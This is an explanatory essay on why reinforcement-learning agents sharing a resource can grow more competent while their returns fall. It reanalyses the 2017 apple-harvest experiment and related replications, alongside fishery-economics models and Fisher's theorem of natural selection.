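# Why agents that keep improving in competence can lower expected returns: multi-agent learning, depletion and the limits of reward tracking

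## What does a reward curve measure, and what changes when agents share a resource?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Researchers usually track this learning with a reward curve, which plots the reward an agent collects against its training time, and they read a rising curve as progress. That reading is mostly right for one agent in an unchanging environment, but it becomes unreliable when several agents learn at the same time and draw on the same supply. Each agent can get better at harvesting while the harvest shrinks, because together they deplete the supply. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, with simulated agents that became so good at gathering apples that for a time they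 had few left to gather. Economists had described much the same problem in fisheries decades earlier, and the terms for it come from both economics and machine learning.

### One agent and its apples

Suppose a single agent is in an orchard laid out as a grid. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as the nearest part of the grid, and takes an action: a step, a turn, or standing still. Moving onto an apple collects it and yields a reward of 1. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. An episode runs for a set number of steps, after which the orchard resets. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as other examples of episodes. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, so an agent that picks forty apples has a return of 40.

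The agent starts with no information about apples. Its first moves are more or less random, and some happen to end on an apple. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions that tend to lead to reward become more frequent, while the agent still occasionally tries other actions in case one is better. Training repeats this over many episodes. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the goal as a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. "Expected" means averaged over chance, since apples may regrow at random and the policy may choose some actions at random.

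Most algorithms give less weight to later rewards. They multiply a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ^t, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The sum of these weighted rewards is the discounted return. An apple a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now if γ is 0.99, and for almost nothing if γ is 0.9.

The discount factor γ can determine whether the orchard survives. Suppose the orchard holds ten apples, and the agent can either take all ten at once and get nothing afterwards, or take one apple per step for a hundred steps while the orchard regrows what it loses. The plain returns are 10 and 100. At γ = 0.99, the slow harvest has a discounted return of about 63, so it still beats stripping the orchard. At γ = 0.8, its discounted return is only 5, so stripping is better. A lone agent can therefore ruin its orchard by learning its task correctly,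 if its designer has set the discount factor low enough. A plot of the plain return would then fall as the agent got better at maximising the discounted return.

This problem mostly goes away for a lone agent with a discount factor near 1, because the agent bears all the consequences of the damage it does. Perolat and colleagues point out that a lone agent that over-harvests could always do better by harvesting more sustainably. When they trained a single agent, with a default discount factor of 0.99, its returns rose steadily and it came close to the best possible policy.

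A rising return is a fair sign of progress here because the rules by which apples grow and moves work stay the same throughout training, and only the policy changes. If the average return climbs from 40 to 60, the cause must be either the policy or luck, and averaging over many episodes removes most of the luck. The average return also describes how things are going in the orchard, at least in terms of apples, since nobody else is there to gain or lose. Even with a single agent, Sutton and Barto are careful about whether a single reward number is an adequate notion of a goal, answering "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

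### Twelve agents and one formula

With eleven more agents in the orchard, the usual model is a Markov game. The orchard's state at any moment includes the position of every agent and every apple. Each agent sees its own part of that state and picks an action. The agents' combined actions, plus chance, determine the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the odds of what happens next depend only on the current state and actions.

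Perolat and colleagues give each agent *i* the goal of maximising its own expected discounted return. For a group of twelve, that return is

$$V_i(\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_{12})=\mathbb{E}\left[r_{i,0}+\gamma\,r_{i,1}+\gamma^2\,r_{i,2}+\cdots\right]$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the reward that agent *i* receives at step *t*, which depends on the state of the orchard and on every agent's actions at that step, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance. The list in brackets on the left contains the policies of all twelve agents, so each agent's return depends on all twelve, but its own learning changes only one of them.

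*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) writes the same quantity as a function of two inputs, the agent's own policy and everyone else's. An agent's best response is the policy that earns it the most when the other agents' policies are held fixed. Separating the inputs also lets us define competence as how well an agent does its own task when the other agents and the state of the resource are held fixed. Neither is held fixed when a reward curve is recorded during training. If an agent's return drops from 60 to 45, it may have become worse at picking apples, the others may have become faster, or there may be fewer apples.

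How much this reduces the curve's usefulness depends on how the agents' rewards are related. If they all receive the same reward, the curve keeps most of its meaning, because a rise for one agent is a rise for all. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the two returns add up to zero however well anyone plays. Two chess programs that improve at the same rate will therefore show flat curves, but their developers can test them against older versions instead. The orchard is a mixed-motive setting, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. All twelve agents do better if apples keep growing, but each also does better with a larger share of them. In such a setting, a falling curve can mean that the whole group is worse off.

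The simplest way to train twelve agents is to give each its own copy of a single-agent algorithm. Each agent learns from its own observations and rewards and treats the others as part of the environment. Agents trained this way are called independent learners. *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) contrasts them with joint-action learners, which also take the other agents' actions into account. Because the other eleven agents are learning too, the same action in the same situation can have different consequences at different times. A walk to the far corner may reliably lead to apples early in training but to bare ground hundreds of episodes later, even though apples grow the same way as before. These changes violate the Markov assumption behind the algorithm, so the guarantees that it will settle on the best policy no longer apply.

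That is a defect for an engineer who wants a reliable algorithm. It was closer to the subject of study for Perolat and colleagues, who wanted to describe what happens when learners have to adapt to other learners, as fishers and farmers often do.

### What the agents share

An orchard open to twelve pickers is a common-pool resource. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom gave the term its usual definition, a resource system large enough that keeping people out is costly but not impossible. Her examples include fishing grounds, groundwater basins, bridges and mainframe computers. Users share the system but not the units they take from it, so fish caught by one boat are no longer available to the next. A weather forecast is also hard to keep from people, but it can't be overused because one person's use leaves no less for anyone else.

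The definition depends on the distinction between stock and flow. The stock is the amount of the resource present, such as the fish in the water or the apples in the orchard. The flow is what the stock regrows and can yield per unit of time. A renewable resource lasts as long as users on average withdraw no more than it replaces. But the rate of replacement depends on the stock. New fish come from existing fish, and in the 2017 apple game apples regrow faster where more apples remain nearby, and not at all where none do. Taking too much now therefore reduces what anyone can take later. Ostrom, in *Reformulating the Commons*, notes that users of a fishery may merely crowd one another within a season, but may also destroy the stock that produces the flow.

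Each agent has an incentive to pick because it gets the whole apple, while the slower regrowth affects all twelve agents. An effect on others' returns that the agent's own reward leaves out is called an externality. Suppose picking one extra apple now reduces later growth by three apples, and the loss falls evenly on everyone. The picker gains one apple and loses a quarter of one, so it comes out ahead, but the group as a whole is down two. If all twelve do the same, each gains one apple and loses three. A learning algorithm that uses only an agent's own reward will push it towards picking, as self-interest would push a person, because that reward leaves out most of the damage.

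The economist H. Scott Gordon made the argument for fishing fleets in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954). He held that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation in fisheries reflected the fact that the sea yielded no economic rent, meaning no surplus of revenue over cost. A fisherman deciding whether to join a fishery looks at the average catch per boat, but the fleet's gain depends on how much his boat adds to the total. Suppose ten boats land ten tonnes each and an eleventh would bring the total from 100 to 104. The newcomer can expect about nine and a half tonnes, more than half of it fish that the others would have caught. If running a boat costs the equivalent of six tonnes, he will join even though the fleet's total catch rises by only four. Boats keep arriving until the average catch barely covers the cost of running a boat, which leaves no surplus.

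*Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) traces Gordon's model to a field study he made on Prince Edward Island in 1951. The numbers of traps and fishermen there had grown substantially, but landings had not risen in years.

Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" gave the problem its popular name. Hardin described a pasture open to all, where each herder gets the full benefit of an extra animal but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing, and he concluded that the herders would ruin it. Karpoff (2021) calls the essay widely influential but conceptually flawed. Hardin blamed free choice in a world of limited capacity and proposed coercion as the remedy, whereas Gordon had already blamed missing property rights. Gordon's diagnosis, unlike Hardin's, implies that someone who can keep others off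 a patch has a reason to avoid depleting it.

Later writers often turned Hardin's pasture into a two-player game. In Ostrom's version, each herder makes a profit of 10 if both limit their animals, and nothing if both graze as many as they like. If only one holds back, that herder loses 1 and the other makes 11. Each herder therefore earns more by not holding back, whatever the other does (11 instead of 10, or 0 instead of −1), so both overgraze and make nothing. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no single player gains by changing its own. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Even a herder who understands the game perfectly would lose 1 by holding back alone.

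The stripped orchard shows how the presence of others can remove an agent's reason to be patient. At γ = 0.99, the lone agent did best to harvest slowly. If there is a one-in-five chance after every step that someone else strips the orchard first, the value of the slow harvest drops from 63 apples to about 5. Grabbing all ten is then the better choice, even though the discount factor has not changed. Ostrom similarly observed that people who have restrained their harvest for years start to discount the future heavily once others can destroy the resource regardless of what they do.

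Her main reply to Hardin was that many people who share a fishery or an irrigation canal can change the rules. They can talk, agree on limits and watch each other, and her book collects cases in which they did. The prisoners in the original prisoner's dilemma, the game that the pasture story copies, cannot change their situation because they are in jail. She did not deny that commons collapse, but she objected to treating a model's constraints as facts about the world. She also assumed that users who only partly understand a resource learn a good deal by trial and error. The herder game leaves out this learning because it has one decision, no stock that shrinks or recovers, and two players who know every payoff in advance. It can show the outcome that self-interest leads to, but not how the players reach it.

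Learning agents in a simulated orchard have a stock to run down and must discover the payoffs for themselves. For that situation, Perolat and colleagues argue, no single number adequately tracks the state of the system. They follow four social outcome metrics instead:

- Efficiency is the total reward the group collects.
- Equality is how evenly that reward is spread over the agents.
- Sustainability is how late in the episode, on average, the rewards come in.
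- Peace is how rarely agents are out of play, since in the apple game one agent can temporarily remove another.

They needed these measures because an agent's return can fall even as its competence rises. An agent from a fully trained group, placed in a full orchard with eleven beginners, should pick far more apples than it did as a beginner. If it instead stays with eleven others that have all become as quick as it has, it may finish the episode with fewer apples than it collected before any of them had learned anything.

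## What happened when learning agents harvested a shared resource?

Perolat and colleagues put twelve untrained agents in one orchard and let them all learn at once. For about 900 episodes, the agents got better at finding apples and their total harvest stayed high, but then it collapsed. At its lowest, around episode 1,500, the harvest was less than half of what it had been at the start, when the agents were still moving at random. The claim that learners can gain competence while their returns fall comes from this experiment, and how well it holds up depends on some details of the set-up.

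### The orchard

The game is a variant of one that behavioural researchers had run with people, who steered a figure around a screen and earned money in proportion to what they collected. In the simulated version, the orchard is a grid with fixed spots where apples can grow. The chance that an empty spot grows a new apple depends on how many apples are within two squares of it.

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
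|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

Leaving a few apples unpicked can greatly increase the total harvest. Suppose five apple spots form a plus sign, far from any others, so that each spot is within two squares of the other four. If a picker always leaves three apples, each of the two empty spots has a 5% chance of regrowing an apple at each step. The picker therefore gets about one apple every ten steps, or around 100 in a 1,000-step episode. A picker who leaves only two apples gets around 30. A picker who takes all five gets only those five, because no apples regrow there before the episode ends.

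Each episode lasts 1,000 steps. The damage from one episode never carries over to the next, but the agents' policies do.

Agents can also fire a beam, five squares wide, that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change either agent's reward, but the target loses that time for picking, and the shooter loses the time it spends chasing and aiming. In the experiments with people, players instead paid a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues argue that a time-out is more realistic because it affects play and not just the scores.

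### The learners

Each agent sees a window of the grid that reaches 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It sees itself in blue and every other agent in red, so it cannot tell its rivals apart. It has eight actions: stepping in any of four directions, turning left or right, firing the beam, and standing still. Its policy has no memory or clock and depends only on the current window, so it cannot account for how many apples remain elsewhere or how much of the episode is left.

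All twelve are independent learners that use deep Q-learning. In this method a neural network takes in the window and puts out eight numbers, one for each action. Each number, written $Q(o,a)$, estimates the discounted return that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ on observing $o$ and then always picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step the algorithm compares this estimate with

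$$r+\gamma\,\max_b Q(o',b)$$

which is the reward the agent has just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action at its next observation, $o'$. It then adjusts the network to narrow the gap. (The formula that Perolat and colleagues print leaves out γ, but their appendix gives a default of 0.99.) The network is small, with two hidden layers of 32 units each.

An agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. At the start of training ε is 1, so every move is random. It then falls linearly to 0.1, so even a fully trained agent makes about a tenth of its moves at random.

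### The lone agent

The lone agent that learned to harvest sustainably served as a control. It was the same kind of learner as the twelve agents, but it trained on a different, much smaller map.

Perolat and colleagues tested the lone agent on a small map because they had designed the large one so that a single agent could not strip it, though several agents working at the same time could do so fairly easily. A lone agent on the large map would have passed the test without learning restraint. On the small map, even a single agent moving at random sometimes takes every apple, so the agent risked depleting the supply and learned to avoid doing so.

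The control therefore shows that this algorithm, with this discount factor, can learn to leave apples unpicked when no other agent is there to take them. Comparing it with the group is less informative, because the map differs as well as the number of agents.

### Plenty, then collapse

Perolat and colleagues call the first 900 or so episodes "naïvety". The agents wander about and eat the apples they happen upon. The group's total reward is already close to its peak, because the apples are dense enough for agents moving at random to find plenty, and the agents gather them slowly enough for more to grow back. Over time the agents learn to head for the denser parts of the orchard. They also learn not to fire the beam, since they find no benefit in it. A video of play after 100 episodes shows plenty of apples until the end of the episode.

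Sustainability, the average time at which the agents collect their apples, was already falling steadily during this period, although the total reward did not reveal a problem. A group that picks at an even pace through a 1,000-step episode has an average collection time of about 500. As the agents got quicker, they picked a larger share of their apples early in the episode, which lowered the average.

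The second phase, which Perolat and colleagues call "tragedy", begins around episode 900. Sustainability starts to drop much faster, and total reward falls steeply with it. In a video from the height of the collapse, the agents have emptied the orchard by about step 500, and no more apples can grow. They spend the rest of the episode walking over bare ground. (Perolat and colleagues say this episode lasts 1,100 steps, but elsewhere they give 1,000.) The regrowth rule may explain why the decline was gradual at first and then abrupt. Thinning a dense clump of apples slows its regrowth, and taking the last apple ends it.

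The harvest began to recover at about episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its starting level, as the agents learned to knock one another out of play, which left fewer of them picking at any one time.

### Did the agents become more competent?

Perolat and colleagues conclude that agents learning at the same time "may continually improve in 'competence' without improving their expected discounted returns". They add that learning may even lower returns when agents become so competent that they deplete the commons.

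The researchers put "competence" in quotation marks and did not measure it separately. They report no direct test, such as placing an agent from episode 1,100 among eleven beginners. Their evidence is the agents' behaviour, above all that they emptied the map of apples. Early in training, twelve agents left apples all over the map at the end of an episode. A thousand episodes later, twelve agents stripped the same map in half an episode, which they could hardly have done without picking faster.

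Better policies may not have been the only cause. The share of random moves also fell during training, on a fixed schedule. An agent whose network could already locate apples at episode 50 would still have made many moves at random, so it would have picked faster later even if the network had stopped improving. Beginners must also sometimes have removed each other by accident, because an agent that chooses at random among eight actions fires its beam one step in eight on average. As they stopped firing, more of them were in the orchard at once.

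Both changes would speed up depletion without making any agent more skilled. The beam cannot explain the whole collapse, because agents also often used up the apples in a run without it. The falling share of random moves is harder to rule out, because the published results do not separate its effect from that of learning.

The experiment supports the claim that the agents became faster harvesters more directly than the claim that each became better at its task with the others held fixed. That task is to maximise discounted return, and picking fast is only a means to it. An agent that takes the last apple of a clump in an otherwise empty orchard is picking fast but doing its task badly. If a rival is about to take the same apple, though, taking it first may be the best available move.

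### Did their discounted returns fall?

A bigger problem is that part of Perolat and colleagues' conclusion is about each agent's discounted return from the start of the episode, but they plot the group's total reward without discounting. With their discount factor, one can rise while the other falls.

With the published settings of γ = 0.99 and 1,000-step episodes, an apple picked at step 500 has a weight of 0.99^500, or about 0.007. If an agent picked apples at a constant rate, the second half of the episode would supply half of its undiscounted return but less than 1% of its discounted return. Losing every apple after step 500 would therefore barely reduce the discounted return measured from the start.

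That number depends on how fast the agents pick in the first hundred or two hundred steps, which Perolat and colleagues do not report. Three invented harvests for a single agent show how much difference this makes. The first represents random play at the start of training. The other two each yield 45 apples and end with a bare orchard at step 500, which fits the published description of the collapse.

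| Invented harvest | Apples | Discounted return from the start | Discounted return, averaged over all 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 apples per step throughout | 100 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.09 per step for 500 steps, then none | 45 | 8.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 per step for 100 steps, 0.0375 per step for the next 400, then none | 45 | 20.4 | 2.5 |

The agents' discounted return, measured from the start, fell by about a tenth if they picked evenly until the orchard was bare, but doubled if they rushed for the apples at the beginning. In the second case, the agents were getting better at what their designers had asked for while gathering less than half as many apples.

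The last column shows the discounted return from each step onwards, averaged over all steps of the episode. By this measure both collapsed harvests are far worse than random play, because an agent standing in a bare orchard at step 600 has no reward left to collect. One could use this measure to defend the original wording, since Q-learning updates its estimates at every step and not just the first, but Perolat and colleagues do not define the discounted return this way.

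A later experiment makes the early rush look likely. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) trained five selfish agents on a version of the same game and measured sustainability as the fraction of the episode that had passed when the average apple was picked. Picking apples at an even rate would give 0.5, but the selfish agents scored 0.1. In a 1,000-step episode, this puts the average pick around step 100, when an apple's discounted weight is still 0.37 at γ = 0.99.

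The average weight of the apples in such a harvest is at least 0.37, because the weights fall steeply at first and then level off. In an evenly spread harvest, the average is 0.10. A group that picked this early could therefore pick 70% fewer apples than a group that spread its picking evenly and still have a higher discounted return from the start.

Perolat and colleagues define an agent's return as the undiscounted sum of its rewards. The average of those returns fell by more than half, so their further remark that learning may decrease returns is correct in that sense. Their curves do not establish the statement about discounted returns.

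Impatience alone does not explain the collapse, since the lone agent learned not to strip its orchard at the same discount factor.

The plotted curve is also a group total, so it could fall without every agent losing. Large gains for a few agents seem unlikely, though, in an orchard without walls. Perolat and colleagues separately analysed a map with no walls and found that the agents that did best early in training kept no lasting advantage. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also reports high equality in this game for every method it compares.

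### Referees and reruns

Three referees reviewed the paper by Perolat and colleagues for the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, and none mentioned discounting. All three found the work interesting or well done, and one called the social outcome metrics a good contribution. The most critical referee asked how many runs the main curves averaged over and what their shaded areas meant. The caption in the published paper includes neither detail, so readers cannot tell whether the collapse happened in every run or how much its timing varied.

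The same referee suspected that a simple linear function would have done as well as the neural network, which was small and not really "deep", and did not see why a time-out was more realistic than a fine. Two of the three referees asked for the source code. Anyone who rebuilds the game from the paper has to guess some details, such as the length of the beam, which is 10 squares in the caption to the main results and 20 in the appendix.

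Several groups have rebuilt the 2017 experiment. Lupu and Precup (2020) came closest to the original in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a study of agents that can give each other rewards. For comparison, they trained ten deep Q-learning agents without that option, and these closely reproduced the 2017 results. Return per agent held up for about 1,000 episodes, then dropped, and stayed low from roughly episode 1,500 to 3,500 before it recovered through tagging.

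The collapse came later and lasted longer than in the original, which suggests that its timing and length depend on the map and settings. Lupu and Precup averaged their curves over four sets of training settings, so the pattern probably does not depend on a single choice of settings.

The result does not seem to depend on Q-learning either. The selfish agents of Eccles and colleagues learned with an actor-critic method, which trains one network output to choose actions and another to estimate future reward. They could fine each other but not remove each other from play. They did well early in training, but as they became more efficient at collecting apples, they exhausted the orchard earlier in each episode and the group's return fell. Joel Leibo co-wrote both papers and both came from DeepMind, so this is not an independent check, but the change of algorithm is still informative.

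The comparison with random play may generalize less well. In the 2026 study, group reward under two of the methods tested rose steeply to an early peak, and by the end of training the agents left hardly any apples on the map when an episode finished. In the 2017 game, reward was close to its maximum before the agents had learned anything. How far a trained group's reward falls below a random group's must depend partly on how easily untrained agents can find apples by chance.

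*Understanding the World to Solve Social Dilemmas Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a simulation of the 2017 problem with three algorithms. One of them, DreamerV2, learns a model that predicts how its surroundings will change. Agents trained with it gathered more apples per head than agents trained with the other two, which lacked such a model, and the predictions helped them avoid eating the last apple in a patch. More capable learning does not have to deplete a resource faster, even when every agent is selfish.

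Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski, working at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, reconstructed the 2017 experiment and trained groups of ten agents with and without the beam. Allowing the beam raised total reward but lowered sustainability, whereas in the original experiment sustainability was lower without the beam. They describe only one trial for each of three conditions, so chance may explain the difference. Others could check with *cpr appropriation*, an open reimplementation that includes the beam, a Q-learning baseline and all four social outcome metrics.

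*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence about the cause. In this version, apples grow back much more slowly. An empty spot with one apple nearby has a 0.1% chance of regrowing an apple at each step, a tenth of the 2017 rate. The researchers trained agents on an open map with proximal policy optimization, a widely used learning algorithm, and varied how each agent was rewarded. When each agent was rewarded only for its own apples, the average return was 67, and on average less than one apple remained on the map. When every agent received the group's total reward, the return was 420 and about 24 apples remained.

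These results are from the end of training, so they do not show a rise followed by a fall. But only the reward differed, while the orchard and the learning algorithm stayed the same. This avoids the weakness of the 2017 control, which changed the map along with the number of agents.

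## How can every agent improve while all of them earn less?

When twelve agents learn at the same time, each one's return depends on the others' new policies as well as its own. If the others' changes reduce an agent's return by more than its own change raises it, its return falls even though it has learned well. This can happen to all twelve at once.

### Two parts of a change in return

Write $\pi_i$ for agent *i*'s policy before a round of learning and $\pi_i'$ for its policy afterwards. Let $\pi_{-i}$ and $\pi_{-i}'$ stand for the other agents' policies before and after. The change in agent *i*'s expected return is then

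$$\Delta V_i=\underbrace{V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})}_{\text{own effect}}+\underbrace{V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}')-V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}_{\text{others' effect}}$$

The own effect is what agent *i* would have gained if it alone had learned. The others' effect is the further change in its return when the other agents switch to their new policies. The equation holds for any agents and any learning method because it only adds and subtracts the same quantity, $V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})$. Researchers could measure that quantity by running the updated agent with copies of the others saved before the update.

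For small learning steps, both effects follow from the slopes of the return. Let $\theta_i$ stand for agent *i*'s parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its policy. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, approximate how one agent's return changes when another agent takes a learning step. Adding the agent's own step to their formula gives

$$\Delta V_i\approx\Delta\theta_i\cdot\nabla_{\theta_i}V_i+\sum_{j\neq i}\Delta\theta_j\cdot\nabla_{\theta_j}V_i$$

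The gradient $\nabla_{\theta_j}V_i$ measures how steeply agent *i*'s return rises or falls with each of agent *j*'s parameters. A naive learner, as Foerster and colleagues call it, moves its parameters a short distance along the gradient of its own return, so $\Delta\theta_i=\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_i}V_i$ for some small positive δ. To first order, this step changes the agent's own return by δ times the squared length of the gradient, which can't be negative. The other agents also follow the gradients of their own returns, and their steps may lower agent *i*'s return.

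Foerster and colleagues gave two naive learners the exact gradients of their expected returns in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so noise could not mislead either one. Both still ended up defecting, for an average reward of about −2 per round. When each learner also took into account how its policy would affect the other's next learning step, they learned to cooperate by playing tit-for-tat.

### Twelve boats and one fish stock

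We can calculate both effects for a simple fishery. Let *X* be the stock of fish. Without fishing, it grows at the rate *rX*(1 − *X*/*K*), where *K* is the largest stock the water can support and *r* is the growth rate of a small, uncrowded stock. Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed or the water is crowded, and fastest when *X* = *K*/2.

Each of *N* boats catches *qX* per season, where *X* is the fish stock and *q* is the boat's skill, meaning its catch rate relative to the stock for a fixed amount of effort. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (Li, Liu and Tu, 2026) traces this model to Gordon and to Schaefer, and describes *q* as a technological parameter. Textbook versions usually hold *q* constant and vary effort, but here effort stays constant while *q* rises.

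The stock settles where growth equals the total catch, so *rX*(1 − *X*/*K*) = *NqX*. If *z* = *Nq*/*r* is the fleet's combined skill relative to the growth rate of the fish, the steady stock is *K*(1 − *z*) and the total yield is *rKz*(1 − *z*).

Suppose one boat raises its skill slightly. Per unit of extra skill, it gains *K*(1 − *z*) because it catches more of the available fish, but loses *Kz*/*N* because the stock shrinks and its existing skill brings in less. Every other boat also loses *Kz*/*N*. When all the boats raise their skill together, each one bears the loss it causes itself plus the *N* − 1 losses caused by the others.

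The table gives the results for twelve boats. The last three columns show the change in one boat's yield per unit of extra skill when the whole fleet improves equally.

| *z* | Stock (× *K*) | Total yield (× *rK*) | Own effect (× *K*) | Others' effect (× *K*) | Total change (× *K*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | +0.675 | −0.275 | +0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.458 | −0.458 | 0 |
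| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 | +0.242 | −0.642 | −0.400 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | +0.025 | −0.825 | −0.800 |

The own effect is positive in every row, meaning that each agent gains from its own improvement. Up to *z* = 0.5, this gain outweighs the harm from the other agents' improvement, so the fleet as a whole earns more as its agents get better. Beyond that point the harm is larger, and the fleet earns less.

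As *z* increases, the stock falls from the start, while the yield rises at first. Near the peak, between *z* = 0.4 and *z* = 0.6, the yield stays within 4% of its maximum, but the stock shrinks by a third. Fleets with *z* = 0.3 and *z* = 0.7 catch the same amount, although the more skilled fleet has less than half as many fish left. The 2017 orchard differs from this fishery, but its total harvest also stayed high for about 900 episodes while sustainability fell.

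In an invented example, *K* is 1,200 tonnes and *r* is 1 per season. At *z* = 0.7, the stock is 360 tonnes and each boat lands 21 tonnes a season.

| Who improves by a tenth | Catch of a boat that improves | Catch of a boat that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 21.00 |
| One boat | 22.65 | 20.59 |
| Eleven boats | 17.71 or more | 16.51 |
| All twelve | 17.71 | – |

A skipper who expects the others to stay as they are gains 1.65 tonnes by improving. One who expects the other eleven to improve gains 1.20 tonnes by improving too (17.71 instead of 16.51). Each skipper therefore gains by improving in either case, but when all twelve do it, each ends up 3.29 tonnes worse off. In the split, the own effect is +1.65 tonnes and the others' effect is −4.94. Because the steps are this large, the exact size of each effect depends on which change is counted first, but the signs and the total stay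 the same.

### Where the improvement stops

Like the apple pickers, each boat keeps taking more as long as its gain exceeds its own share of the damage. The gain is *K*(1 − *z*) and the share is *Kz*/*N*. They are equal at the Nash equilibrium, *z* = *N*/(*N* + 1).

For twelve boats, *z* is then 12/13, or about 0.92, and the total yield is 0.071*rK*, compared with a maximum of 0.25*rK*. In the example, each boat lands 7 tonnes a season instead of the 25 it could have landed. A single boat bears all of the damage it causes, so it stops at *z* = 0.5, which gives the maximum yield.

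The equilibrium yield falls as more boats join, from 0.222*rK* with two to below 0.01*rK* with a hundred. *Spatial ecology, optimal control and game theoretical fishing problems* (2022) reaches a similar result in a more elaborate model, where there is a Nash equilibrium in which the total harvest goes to zero as the number of players grows. But a shared resource isn't always driven to zero. Vahmian and Paarporn (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, study several populations that draw on one resource and find a unique symmetric equilibrium. The resource level falls as the number of populations grows, but under some conditions it never reaches zero.

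Learning agents can get stuck at such an outcome. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) reports that agents trained with proximal policy optimization over-harvested in the apple game and did not recover even with prolonged training.

### What the fishery model leaves out

The calculation assumes that boats keep fishing for the same number of hours even as they become more skilled. A boat that learns to catch fish twice as fast could instead fish for half as long and leave the stock no worse off. The model also assumes that skill requires no resources and that fish are spread evenly, whereas a stripped patch of the orchard stayed bare for the rest of the episode. The model explains why agents can earn less as they improve, but not when the collapse of 2017 should have begun.

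The other main assumption is a steady state, meaning that each boat judges a change in skill by its catch after the stock has settled, which could take many seasons. If all twelve boats in the example improve by a tenth, each one's catch at first rises from 21 to 23.1 tonnes, since the stock is still 360 tonnes. The catch falls back below 21 in just under two seasons and eventually settles at 17.7. The stock also takes longer to settle when it is smaller, because it approaches its new level at a rate of roughly *r*(1 − *z*). At *z* = 0.9, it takes about ten seasons to complete most of the change.

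A myopic learner, one that looks only at its current catch, would therefore have no reason to stop raising *q* before *z* = 1, where the steady stock is zero. Its current catch is *qX*, which rises with *q* at any given stock *X*. By the definition of competence used so far, which holds the other agents and the resource fixed, a boat with a higher *q* is always more competent, even when its extra skill lowers its own long-run catch.

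Most learners are somewhere between perfect patience and myopia, because they discount. Suppose a boat discounts future catches at a rate ρ per season and considers a small, permanent rise in its own skill, starting from a steady state. The extra fish arrive at once and the damage arrives gradually, so discounting shrinks the damage more. Raising skill then pays until

$$z=\left(1+\frac{\rho}{r}\right)\frac{N}{N+1}$$

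For a lone boat, this stopping point reaches *z* = 1 when the discount rate ρ equals *r*. Li and colleagues similarly note that a sole owner may rationally liquidate a stock that grows more slowly than other investments. With twelve boats, the stopping point reaches *z* = 1 at a discount rate of only *r*/12.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates a fully myopic agent that fishes a stock growing by the same logistic rule. The agent maximises its profit in each period and ignores what happens to the stock. The simulation caps its catch at 1.5 times the stock's maximum regrowth per period, and the agent catches that much for as long as the fish last. Regrowth therefore replaces at most two thirds of each full catch, and the fishery collapses. A fixed rule of catching a third of the cap each period avoids the collapse.

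Real skippers raise their skill by buying equipment that seems to work for other boats, rather than by calculus, and the less successful boats leave. Dercole, Prieu and Rinaldi (2011), in *Technological change and fisheries sustainability*, model this kind of competition. Boats with slightly different technology enter the fleet, fish the same stock, and replace the existing boats if they earn more. A fleet that starts with primitive equipment improves it over time, while the stock declines and the yield rises. If the boats have a high basic catching power, or the rules protect scarce fish only weakly, the stock then collapses suddenly.

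A fleet gets a clearer warning in the simple fishery, where the yield starts to fall when the stock is still at half of *K*. In the model of Dercole and colleagues, the yield keeps rising almost until the collapse, so a fleet watching its landings would see little wrong. They stress that their model is purely theoretical and could hardly be fitted to any real fishery.

### The same split in evolutionary theory

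Evolutionary biologists have argued about a very similar split since 1930, when the geneticist Ronald Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the theorem, natural selection increases a population's mean fitness by an amount equal to the genetic variance in fitness, where fitness is roughly success in leaving descendants. A variance is an average of squares and can't be negative, so selection never pushes mean fitness down.

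Many biologists took Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection to mean that average fitness always rises. They later found simple models in which it fell, and concluded that the theorem was wrong. *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) describes how George Price resolved the confusion in the 1970s by showing that the theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that selection itself produces. Fisher called the rest "deterioration of the environment", and an individual's environment includes the other members of its population.

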